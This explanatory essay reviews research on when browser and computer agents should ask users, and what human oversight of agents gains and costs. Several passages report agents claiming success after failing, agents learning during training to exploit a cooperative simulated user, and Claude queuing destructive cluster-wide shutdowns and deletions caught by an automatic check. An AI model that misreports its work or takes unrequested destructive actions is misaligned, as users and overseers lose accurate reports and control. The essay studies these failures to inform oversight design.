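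This makes the agent consider at every step whether to ask, but a threshold on uncertainty doesn't account for the loss. If the scores behaved like p and the threshold were 0.3, the agent would ask about the drink and buy the ticket without asking, the opposite of what it should do under the rule. The score can also be wrong, since an agent that has misread the timetable will rate its uncertainty near 0 just when the user most needs it to ask.

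The loss is often harder to estimate than the probability, because it depends on the user's life. Arriving half an hour late may not matter to the employee on an ordinary Friday but may matter a great deal on the day of a job interview. The agent can't learn about the interview from the shuttle company's website. Developers can at least set a minimum loss for each kind of action, for instance by counting every payment as a possible loss of the full price.

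Rough estimates are often good enough. The ticket question is worth 18 times what it costs, so asking would still be worthwhile if p were 0.3% instead of 5%. The drink is a close call, but a wrong decision there wastes only five cents. The rule is least helpful when the possible loss is enormous and its probability is tiny. If a mistake would cost $5,000, the question is worth $4.50 at a probability of 1 in 1,000 but less than five cents at 1 in 100,000, and no one can tell which probability applies to a single click. For such actions, a fixed requirement to ask is more sensible than a calculation.

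### Asking first or correcting later

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a working method based on this kind of reasoning. REVOIR belongs to the same family of models as the off-switch game, in which an uncertain agent gains by letting a person decide.

A language model first lists several things the user might have meant and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For a possible question, the software then simulates the user's answer under each interpretation and scores the action that would follow. The agent asks only if the expected score after the answer, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected score of acting now.

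REVOIR differs here from methods that choose whichever question removes the most uncertainty. The agent may be completely uncertain whether the employee prefers a paper or an electronic ticket, but asking doesn't help if the company only issues electronic ones.

In a test on household chores, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of a simulated person's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

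In another test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and REVOIR then often found no advantage in asking first. This fits the rule, because L shrinks to the time and effort of making the correction. If the employee can change her seat for free, fixing a wrong one takes perhaps twenty seconds, about as long as answering a question, and she spends that time only when the agent is wrong. But she has to notice the mistake, and people in the Magentic-UI studies often didn't. An easy correction is therefore a good reason not to ask about a seat that appears in large type on the confirmation page, but a poor reason not to ask about a pick-up point in the small print.

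Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications the longer they reasoned. Longer reasoning may give them more grounds for a guess. If browser agents behave the same way, more time to think could make them ask less often without improving their guesses about the user. The tests used simulated users and no websites, so they don't show whether this happens with browser agents.

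### Magentic-UI's instruction to try first

Magentic-UI uses written instructions instead of weighing costs in this way. Its developers wrote a short description of the user for the model that assigns each step to a part of the system. Under this description, the model can ask the user to clarify the task or to help when the system is stuck, for example at a CAPTCHA. The description also includes the instruction to "do your best to complete the task with other agents before asking the user". The "other agents" are the parts of Magentic-UI that browse, write code and handle files.

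Trying before asking is a good policy when the agent meets an obstacle. If it can't open a drop-down menu, it can detect the failure, and a second attempt may spare the user an interruption. A wrong choice produces no such signal. Clicking the 8:00 departure works even if the employee would have wanted the 8:30, and an estimated youth price at the aquarium looks like progress. An agent that follows this instruction closely will therefore ask when it is stuck, but not when it has made a wrong choice.

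Five of the twelve participants in the user study wanted more clarifying questions when their request left details open. One said that an agent looking for a restaurant might ask about the budget and whether the user is vegan. Two preferred to answer several questions at once, which fits the rule. Asked separately, three questions worth $0.30 each don't justify interruptions that cost $0.50 each, but asked together they are worth $0.90 and justify one interruption.

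Mozannar and colleagues chose their wording by testing the system informally. They acknowledge that they had no data on when best to interrupt someone, and suggest that tests with simulated users could provide some. In one such test, a language model with hints about each task played the user, and accuracy on 162 general research tasks rose from 30.3% to 51.9%.

Magentic-UI asked this simulated user for help in only 10% of the tasks, so those questions can explain at most 10 of the nearly 22 percentage points. The simulated user also commented on the plans, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. The test shows that a knowledgeable helper is useful, but it gives little evidence about when to call one.

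### What blind users weren't told

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins with a week-long study of people who can't see the options an agent passes over. Four blind or low-vision people used TaxyAI, an open-source browser agent, for their own tasks. They made 638 requests, 576 of which were for tasks the website supported.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task correctly | 189 |
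| It reported success but had plainly failed | 113 |
| It reported success after filling a gap in the request by itself | 107 |
| It reported success after picking one of several options that fitted | 75 |
| It didn't finish | 92 |

In 182 cases, nearly a third of the total, the agent made a choice that the user should have made. One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours shared the lowest price, and the agent put one of them in the cart without mentioning the others. In interviews, participants said they hadn't known about the alternatives in 95% of such situations, though the interviews seem to have covered only about a dozen ambiguous tasks.

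By the invented numbers above, the agent shouldn't ask which flavour of drink to buy, but for a blind user the question may well be worth asking. A sighted person would probably see the wrong flavour in the cart and swap it, while someone who relies on the agent's report may not find out until the bottles arrive. If that raises the loss from $1 to $3, the question is worth $1.35 and the agent should ask. The user may also want to choose the flavour herself, but this affects the result only if somebody includes it in L.

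### How Morae decides to pause

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built on TaxyAI, looked for such choices at every step. It ran on GPT-4o and worked in three stages.

First, the model identifies which planned actions it must take before any question makes sense. For the sparkling water, it should sort the products by price before it checks whether several tie for cheapest. Next, it writes questions for itself about possible ambiguities, such as "Do several products share the lowest price?", and answers them. It can also mark a question as unanswerable or unimportant and move on.

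In the last stage, Morae pauses if it has found an ambiguity and has enough information about the options. If it has found an ambiguity but lacks details such as the flavours or ratings, it collects them first. If it has found no ambiguity, it continues. When it pauses, it creates a small form with labelled buttons and text fields that work with a screen reader, so the user doesn't have to describe her choice in a sentence.

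Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. A pause counted as right only if it came at the exact step the researchers had marked. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were right, and recall is the share of necessary pauses that it made.

| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
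| Instruction to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Self-questioning at the start only | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Self-questioning at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

In the first row, the model had been told to pause when the user's preference was unclear and given three examples, but it still missed four out of five necessary pauses. A written instruction alone therefore seems unreliable. Having the model question itself at every step caught many more of the necessary pauses but also added many needless ones. Requiring the agent to complete the necessary actions first nearly doubled precision, so many of the needless pauses probably came from asking before it had looked.

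Morae beat Operator overall by 55.2% to 53.1%, but the result depends on how many tasks need a pause. Morae did better on tasks that needed one and worse on the rest. Based on the published success rates, it does better overall only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study 32% did, and with that mix Operator would have been slightly ahead. Peng and colleagues had also designed Morae's checks around other requests from the same four people, an advantage Operator didn't have.

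### Ten users compare Morae with Operator

Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and plain TaxyAI for tasks on a shopping site, in a calendar and in a document editor.

| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, apparently out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |
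| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Morae was the slowest agent, but all the users liked it best. They spent most of the extra time making choices and evidently thought it worthwhile, though someone who books the same shuttle every day might not.

Morae's results can't be attributed to the pauses alone. Morae also played a sound for each action, confirmed results and explained how to do a task with the user's own screen reader, while screen readers couldn't access Operator's remote browser. To measure the effect of the pauses, the researchers would have had to compare Morae with an otherwise identical version without pauses.

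One participant was happy for the agent to proceed by itself but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how necessary a pause is, with a lower threshold for payments than for scrolling. That would bring Morae closer to Horvitz's scheme, since the lower threshold also accounts for the loss from a wrong action.

People using newer agents still want to be asked. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, participants wanted the agent to request missing information and confirm its assumptions before acting. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own."

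### Predicting when people will step in

Developers can train a model on recordings of real users to predict when they would intervene, instead of having it look for ambiguities. Guo and colleagues did this with CowCorpus, their collection of 400 recorded browser tasks. At each step, the model based its prediction on the page, the history and the agent's next action. An agent could use these predictions to ask when the user would probably have stepped in.

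Training raised step accuracy, the share of steps for which the prediction was right, by a reported 61.4–63.4 percentage points over the untrained models. Google's open model Gemma 27B, for example, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. It had a lot of room to improve because, before training, it predicted an intervention at almost nine steps in ten.

A program that never predicted an intervention would also score the trained model's 85.3% accuracy, because people stepped in at only about one step in seven. The published rates imply that the test contained 251 steps with 37 interventions, and that the model caught eight of them and raised eight false alarms. That is better than never predicting an intervention if catching one helps more than a false alarm hurts, but the model still missed 29.

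Guo and colleagues use a second measure for timing. For each real intervention, the printed formula is

score = σ(correct − 0.2 × Σ d²) / σ(1)

Here "correct" is 1 if the model predicted an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of steps between each earlier false alarm and the right step. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1. A model that hits the right step after one false alarm two steps earlier scores 0.75.

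The trained Gemma reached an average of 0.303, barely above the 0.293 of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no special training. But under the formula, a program that never asks would score σ(0)/σ(1), or about 0.68, which is higher than every model in the comparison. The published table lists that program at 0, and the appendix has no explanation. The researchers may have counted every missed intervention as 0, which would be reasonable, but as long as this is unclear, the timing scores are weak evidence.

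Even a perfect prediction of when users will step in would miss some questions the agent should ask. People step in only when they notice something, and a question is often most useful when they would have objected if they had known. A model trained on their behaviour could learn to ask about the brand of toothpaste, which users care about and can see, but not about the aquarium's estimated youth price, which most people let pass.

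### PlowPilot

Guo and colleagues built the trained models into PlowPilot, a Chrome extension that asks the user only when the model predicts she will intervene. PlowPilot uses the same agent as the original recordings. Sixteen people tried it and answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than those for the earlier version.

The researchers attribute the gain solely to the predictions, because nothing else in the software had changed. But the participants were also different: only four of the original 20 came back, perhaps the most enthusiastic ones, and the other twelve had never used the earlier version. Nobody was randomly assigned to a version.

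Guo and colleagues justify combining the two groups by reporting that the groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. One group had four people, so such a test would detect only very large differences. For two of the six questions, they say only that the p-value was above 0.01, so those differences may have been significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

A percentage is also an odd way to describe such ratings, because it depends on the number at which the scale starts. Agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25, an increase of 30%. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have given an increase of 39%.

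The improvement may still be real, and participants did feel that PlowPilot avoided needless interruptions. But they may have liked it because it asked less often, regardless of when it asked. A comparison with a version that asks equally often but at random moments would settle this and be easy to run.

### Agents trained to ask

In 2026, several groups tested whether newer models ask better questions. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the missing or blurred information.

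On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with complete information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Claude asked about 61% of the missing details, and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%. For both models, only about half of the questions concerned a missing detail.

The drop makes the agents' individual decisions look worse than they were, because an agent had to find every gap to solve a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, would find all four only 14% of the time, but a shuttle booking may have only one gap that matters.

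Asking questions at the start is useful for budgets and diets, but it can't replace asking during the task, even if the user would rather answer everything at once. In a further experiment, Claude found 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Likewise, the employee's agent can't know that two departures would suit her until it opens the timetable.

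Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for asking about real gaps and penalties for irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it hadn't trained on. This is encouraging, but a browser agent would have to learn from messier situations where nobody has listed the gaps in advance.

Training can also teach agents unwanted behavior. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents learned to ask whether the user had anything to add, because the overly cooperative simulated user would reply with the next part of its hidden request. A real employee would answer "no", because she doesn't know that the 8:00 is full. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents that acted without confirmation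 after training.

Current phone and computer agents still don't ask for most of the details they need from the user. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents that have a record of the user's past behaviour, so a good agent looks up what it can and asks only about the rest. The best agent asked about 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary.

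When the task in *PersonaCUABench* was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Many of the questions were poor. Of the 609 that all the models asked, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 24% were about something she had left out.

A direct request had a much stronger effect on the agents. On tasks that involved an action, the agents asked in 78% of runs when the simulated user wanted to review the action first, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. The employee can therefore make the agent more likely to ask by adding "check with me before you book" to her request. The agents still didn't ask in about one run in five, so for the payment she is better off with an approval that the software enforces.

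## What oversight gains and what it costs

A pause button, a sign-in form and an approval before the payment all take up some of the employee's time. Designers who think this time is well spent rely on an argument with several premises:

- Agents make mistakes often enough to matter.
- A person supervising an agent notices its mistakes in time.
- Correcting the agent takes her less effort than doing the task herself.
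- So a person and an agent together do better than either would alone.

If agents never booked the wrong shuttle, checking their work would waste the user's time. Checking also doesn't help if she misses the mistakes, and if correcting them takes longer than booking the shuttle, she might as well book it herself.

### How often agents fail in 2026

On WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, OpenAI's Operator scored 20 percentage points below people in January 2025. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent had reached 78% by April 2026. Agents now do about as well as people on these sites, but the paper puts their success at only about 20% on crowded professional software that requires specialist judgment.

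Real websites also have problems that most benchmarks leave out. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such problems in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They had agents do 519 tasks twice, on a normal copy of a website and on an altered one. The altered copy might respond slowly, contain a phishing email or display "Saved" when the server had saved nothing. A competent user could detect and work around every change. The researchers scored each run by the data on the server, so an agent got no credit for merely claiming success.

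| | Success on normal sites | Success on altered sites | Failed, among altered-site runs the agent declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | – |
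| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | – |

The people did only 140 of the tasks, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the agents'. On normal sites the best agent did almost as well as people trying a task for the first time, but on altered sites it was about 22 percentage points behind them.

In three quarters of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent ended the run with a required change missing, rather than getting stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a return on an imitation of Amazon, received a false success message and finished without checking the order. In the shuttle booking, the equivalent would be a "Booking confirmed" page when no booking had been made. The employee could discover this by opening her list of bookings, but a developer could also require the agent to check the list.

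Yin and colleagues chose the changes to cause trouble, so there is no reason to expect more than half of an agent's completion reports to be false in ordinary browsing. The models they tested also have stronger successors now. But even the best model tested failed more than a quarter of the tasks on normal sites, so agents using models of early 2026, at least, err often enough to matter.

The assumption that people notice errors in time is weaker. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies missed many errors that looked like progress, so people could also miss a false confirmation, which looks like success.

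Agents also sometimes act on a scale too large for anyone to follow. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes on about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check caught the commands before they ran. To catch them through a live view, a person would have had to be watching at that moment and immediately understand what the commands would do.

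### When correcting costs more than doing

People in the study by Yin and colleagues took a median of 76 seconds to do a task on a normal site and 32 seconds to repeat it. Mozannar and colleagues report that in 2025 Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds on the web tasks it got right and 237 seconds on those it got wrong. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but watching an agent do a short task from start to finish may well take longer than doing it yourself.

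Supervision saves time if

s + p × d × f < t

Here t is the time the task takes by hand, and s is the time the user spends writing the request, answering questions and checking. The agent fails with probability p, the user notices a failure with probability d, and fixing it takes her time f. Suppose a task takes 76 seconds by hand, the agent fails 30% of the time, and the user notices 70% of the failures and redoes those tasks by hand. Repairs then take an average of 16 seconds per task, so the agent saves her time only if s is under 60 seconds. For a two-hour hotel search, that limit would be far higher. The formula doesn't count the failures she misses, which are 9% of all tasks in this example.

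Repairs can take surprisingly long. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six employees of a large company who used language models daily each examined recordings of three failed tasks. They spent about 15 minutes finding the mistakes and another 15 or so rewriting the agent's plans. The mistakes were mostly small, such as clicking the "+" next to "children" to add an adult on Booking.com. The rewritten plans had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than the plans Magentic-UI had learned by itself.

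Suppose each successful run saves the user five minutes. Raising the success rate by roughly five percentage points would then save her about 16 seconds per run on average, so she would need nearly 40 runs to recover the ten minutes she spent on each task. One participant didn't want to write such detailed instructions because "I would have already been able to do that myself."

These participants worked from recordings. A user with access to the live browser could click the right "+" herself, which takes a few seconds once she has spotted the problem. For a single booking, taking over is much quicker than writing guidance, but the agent may make the same mistake the next day.

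Liu and colleagues had the agent write its own guidance instead. Their system, ReUseIt, runs a task and several variations of it five times each. It turns the failures into checks, such as whether a field shows the right number of adults, and the successes into ways to recover. If a check fails, the agent retries up to three times before it calls the user and explains where it is stuck. The success rate on 15 groups of tasks rose from 24.2% to 70.1%.

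GPT-4o judged those runs, and it agreed with a person on only 78% of the sample the researchers audited. The method also needs about 20 practice runs per task, which makes sense for a shuttle the employee books every day but not for a single trip. The practice runs for the shuttle would have to stop before the payment.

A takeover doesn't help if the user can't work out how to use the page either. Hao and colleagues therefore built DOMSteer, a Chrome extension that adds explanations to a page or highlights the control the user needs, while the user does the task. In a test with 12 people, participants finished 25% faster with DOMSteer than with a chat-based assistant, and they got every task right, compared with 91.7% with the assistant. This kind of guidance is a reasonable alternative for complicated software, which agents still handle poorly.

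### Magentic-UI's simulated users

The best-known evidence that a little help can greatly improve an agent's results comes from Magentic-UI's test with simulated users on GAIA, a set of general research questions. Mozannar and colleagues tried two kinds of simulated user, neither of which could use a browser or any other tool. One ran on GPT-4o, like the agent, but had notes on how to solve each task. The other ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and had no notes.

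| Magentic-UI on GPT-4o | Accuracy on 162 tasks | Tasks in which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – |
| User with notes | 51.9% | 10% |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |

Magentic-UI solved about 35 more tasks with a simulated user that had notes from the people who wrote the questions. But in about 29 tasks Magentic-UI produced no answer and the user supplied one, which could account for most of the gain. The notes often contained the solution. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it, but it still did in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself.

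There is a different reason to doubt the result for the stronger model. When Magentic-UI ran on o4-mini without a user, it scored 42.5% on GAIA's test questions. The supervised run used different questions, but its similar score suggests that a weak agent with a strong supervisor did about as well as the supervisor's model would have done as the agent.

Mozannar and colleagues call the gains a lower bound because real users can step in at any time, not only when asked. But real users also get distracted and don't have the solution in front of them. The researchers also say that helping the agent took a fraction of the effort of doing the tasks by hand, which is plausible, but they didn't measure anyone's time. The informed user made the agent much better, but the pair still scored far below people working alone, who get about 92% on GAIA.

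*CowPilot* (2025) introduced the Chrome extension that Guo and colleagues later used for their recordings. The extension's agent can work alone or share the task with the user, and the paper recommends sharing for complex tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list CowPilot among the systems that performed better with a person than without one.

Users did 16% of the steps in those recordings, but their share of the effort was probably higher, because they also had to watch the agent's steps to know when to act.

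### Pairs compared with the better of the two

A supervised agent can do better than an unsupervised one and still do worse than its supervisor would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Working together improved on the better of the two when people were better than the AI, but fell short of it when the AI was better.

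Most of those systems were older tools that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included the AI working alone, so the comparison between the pairs and whichever of the person or the AI did better alone is much less certain than the comparison between the pairs and people alone. The first comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because they have to beat the higher of two scores, which may be higher partly by luck.

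Simple arithmetic shows why a person can make a good AI system worse. Suppose the agent is right with probability a, and the user rejects wrong results at rate d and right ones at rate f. If every rejected wrong result gets corrected and every rejected right one is lost, the pair is right with probability

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

Participants using the old Magentic-UI interface rejected about 54% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. With these rates, supervision would have the following effect:

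| Agent alone | Agent with this supervisor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 87% | 87% |
| 95% | 90% |

The same supervisor who improves a mediocre agent's results therefore worsens those of a very good one. In practice, she may lose only time when she rejects a correct result, because she can redo the task. But the direction of the effect agrees with what Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024, and it matters for browser agents because people used to outperform them on nearly every website and no longer do.

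The table treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly paying for a booking is much worse than wrongly refusing one, supervision can be worthwhile even with an excellent agent. Given the rates above, supervising an agent with 99% accuracy is still worthwhile if a wrong payment is at least 15 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. A non-refundable flight easily meets this threshold, but a $12 shuttle may not.

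For some tasks, the better of the two can't work alone. An agent without the employee's password, for example, can't book on a site that requires a login. In the newer analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A booking could be divided this way, with the agent comparing departures and the employee logging in and approving the payment. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too, so the division itself may not have caused the improvement.

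### How many tasks one person can supervise

Many people who have tried closely supervising a single agent see little point in it. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Mozannar and colleagues believe that running many tasks at once could make even mediocre agents useful, since each can make some progress before a person finishes the job. They see people's ability to manage the agents as the main limit.

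The limit is easy to estimate. If an agent works for w minutes by itself and then needs r minutes of the user's attention, she can keep

n = (w + r) / r

tasks running without making any of them wait. With w = 10 and r = 2, she can run six. If she also needs a minute to remember what each task was about, r rises to 3 and she can run only four. To make returning easier, two participants in the study suggested a short summary of where each task stood.

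Faster agents reduce the number of tasks she can supervise at once. If the agent needs only four minutes instead of ten, and r is still 3, she can supervise only two. In this example, she can't finish more than 20 tasks an hour, no matter how many agents she starts, because each task takes three minutes of her time. To get more done, she has to spend less time on each task, either by checking the results faster or by making fewer checks.

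The estimate assumes that the agents need her at evenly spaced times. But login requests from a hotel site, an airline and the shuttle company may all arrive within the same minute, and her hold on a seat can expire while she deals with the other two. She should therefore run fewer tasks in parallel than the formula gives, unless the tasks can wait.

### Moving supervision before or after the task

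A user can save attention by settling the important choices before the agent starts. Co-planning can clear up an ambiguous request and add information that only she has. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent would look on Amazon, but she may know that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. Changing one line of the plan takes her much less time than returning the wrong charger. Seven of the twelve participants edited their plans, usually to add preferences.

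But a plan can create false confidence. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The researchers varied how much participants took part in planning and execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user stepped in where necessary during execution. However, plans that merely looked plausible easily led users to misjudge how far they could trust the agent.

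This is understandable, because a plan contains only what the agent intends to do. "Choose a shuttle that arrives before nine" is a good step, but the employee can't tell from it that the agent will later misread the timetable.

Programmers have had more practice with agents than most people, and they supervise mainly before and after the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Some wrote detailed rules beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many planned with the agent and split the work into small pieces. The developers rarely watched the agent work and most often described reviewing the result.

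The developers didn't watch partly because each small piece was quick to run and easy to test. Stepping in also didn't always help. One developer found that redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, improve the request and start again. The InterruptBench results also suggest that intervening doesn't always help.

Reviewing afterwards has its own problems. Agents produce a lot of code, and the developers found it harder to understand than their own. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. So they skimmed, and many assumed that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed the tests. Some trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about.

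Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything that several agents write. But trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is risky, because users are least able to notice mistakes there. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that other people would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

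Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the participants gave their agents relatively small tasks, so other people may work differently. Code also differs from websites because a programmer can usually hold back faulty code until somebody has reviewed it, while a booking takes effect immediately. The employee can review a price comparison, a draft or a full shopping cart after the agent has finished it, but she has to check the payment before it goes through unless the ticket is refundable.

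### What experienced users do

Usage data from Anthropic suggest that people move away from approving each action as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the company examined millions of interactions for a study published in February 2026. New users let the software approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%, according to a summary by the wiki jc-aiwiki.

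The same users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to the wiki. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of Anthropic's own summary, describes this as letting Claude run and stepping in only when needed. The Decoder concludes from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are defensible, since the rate nearly doubled but remained low.

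The rise doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users watch more closely. Someone who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so part of the difference may have existed from the start.

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". But users may have held back because a task was important or because they had no time to check an hour's work, so the data can't show that they were too cautious.

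### Keeping people in control or reducing supervision

Mozannar and colleagues want agents designed so that people stay in control. They expect human involvement to remain essential even with much more reliable agents, so that people keep their agency, resolve unforeseen ambiguities and help agents adapt to a changing world. This argument holds even if agents become more accurate than people, since the employee may still want to choose her own seat.

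Designing an agent to give users control doesn't guarantee that they exercise it. Even if a company requires approval for every action, users may approve without reading. If something then goes wrong, they are blamed for a decision they never really made.

Anthropic argues for less supervision of individual actions. Besides its experiment with paid testers, it examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, where a model checks the actions. Company developers who adopted auto mode also submitted about 25% more code changes.

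Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. They may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and the most productive developers may have been the first to switch. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the two positions are closer than they appear. They disagree mainly about ordinary actions and how much evidence a provider needs before it stops asking users for approval.

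Benchmarks alone are not enough evidence. When Yin and colleagues altered a site, agents failed on average about half of the tasks they had solved on the normal version. Rare mistakes are also hard to rule out by counting successes. If an agent makes n payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show fewer than one wrong payment in 10,000, a provider would need about 30,000 correct payments in a row, and a new model or a redesigned website could make that record out of date.

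For a single user, a much shorter record may be enough if the stakes are low. After 100 correct shuttle bookings, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 3%. At $12 a ticket, the expected loss is at most 36 cents per booking, so the employee could reasonably stop approving these payments. For a $2,000 flight, the expected loss with the same record would be up to $60, so she should keep checking those.
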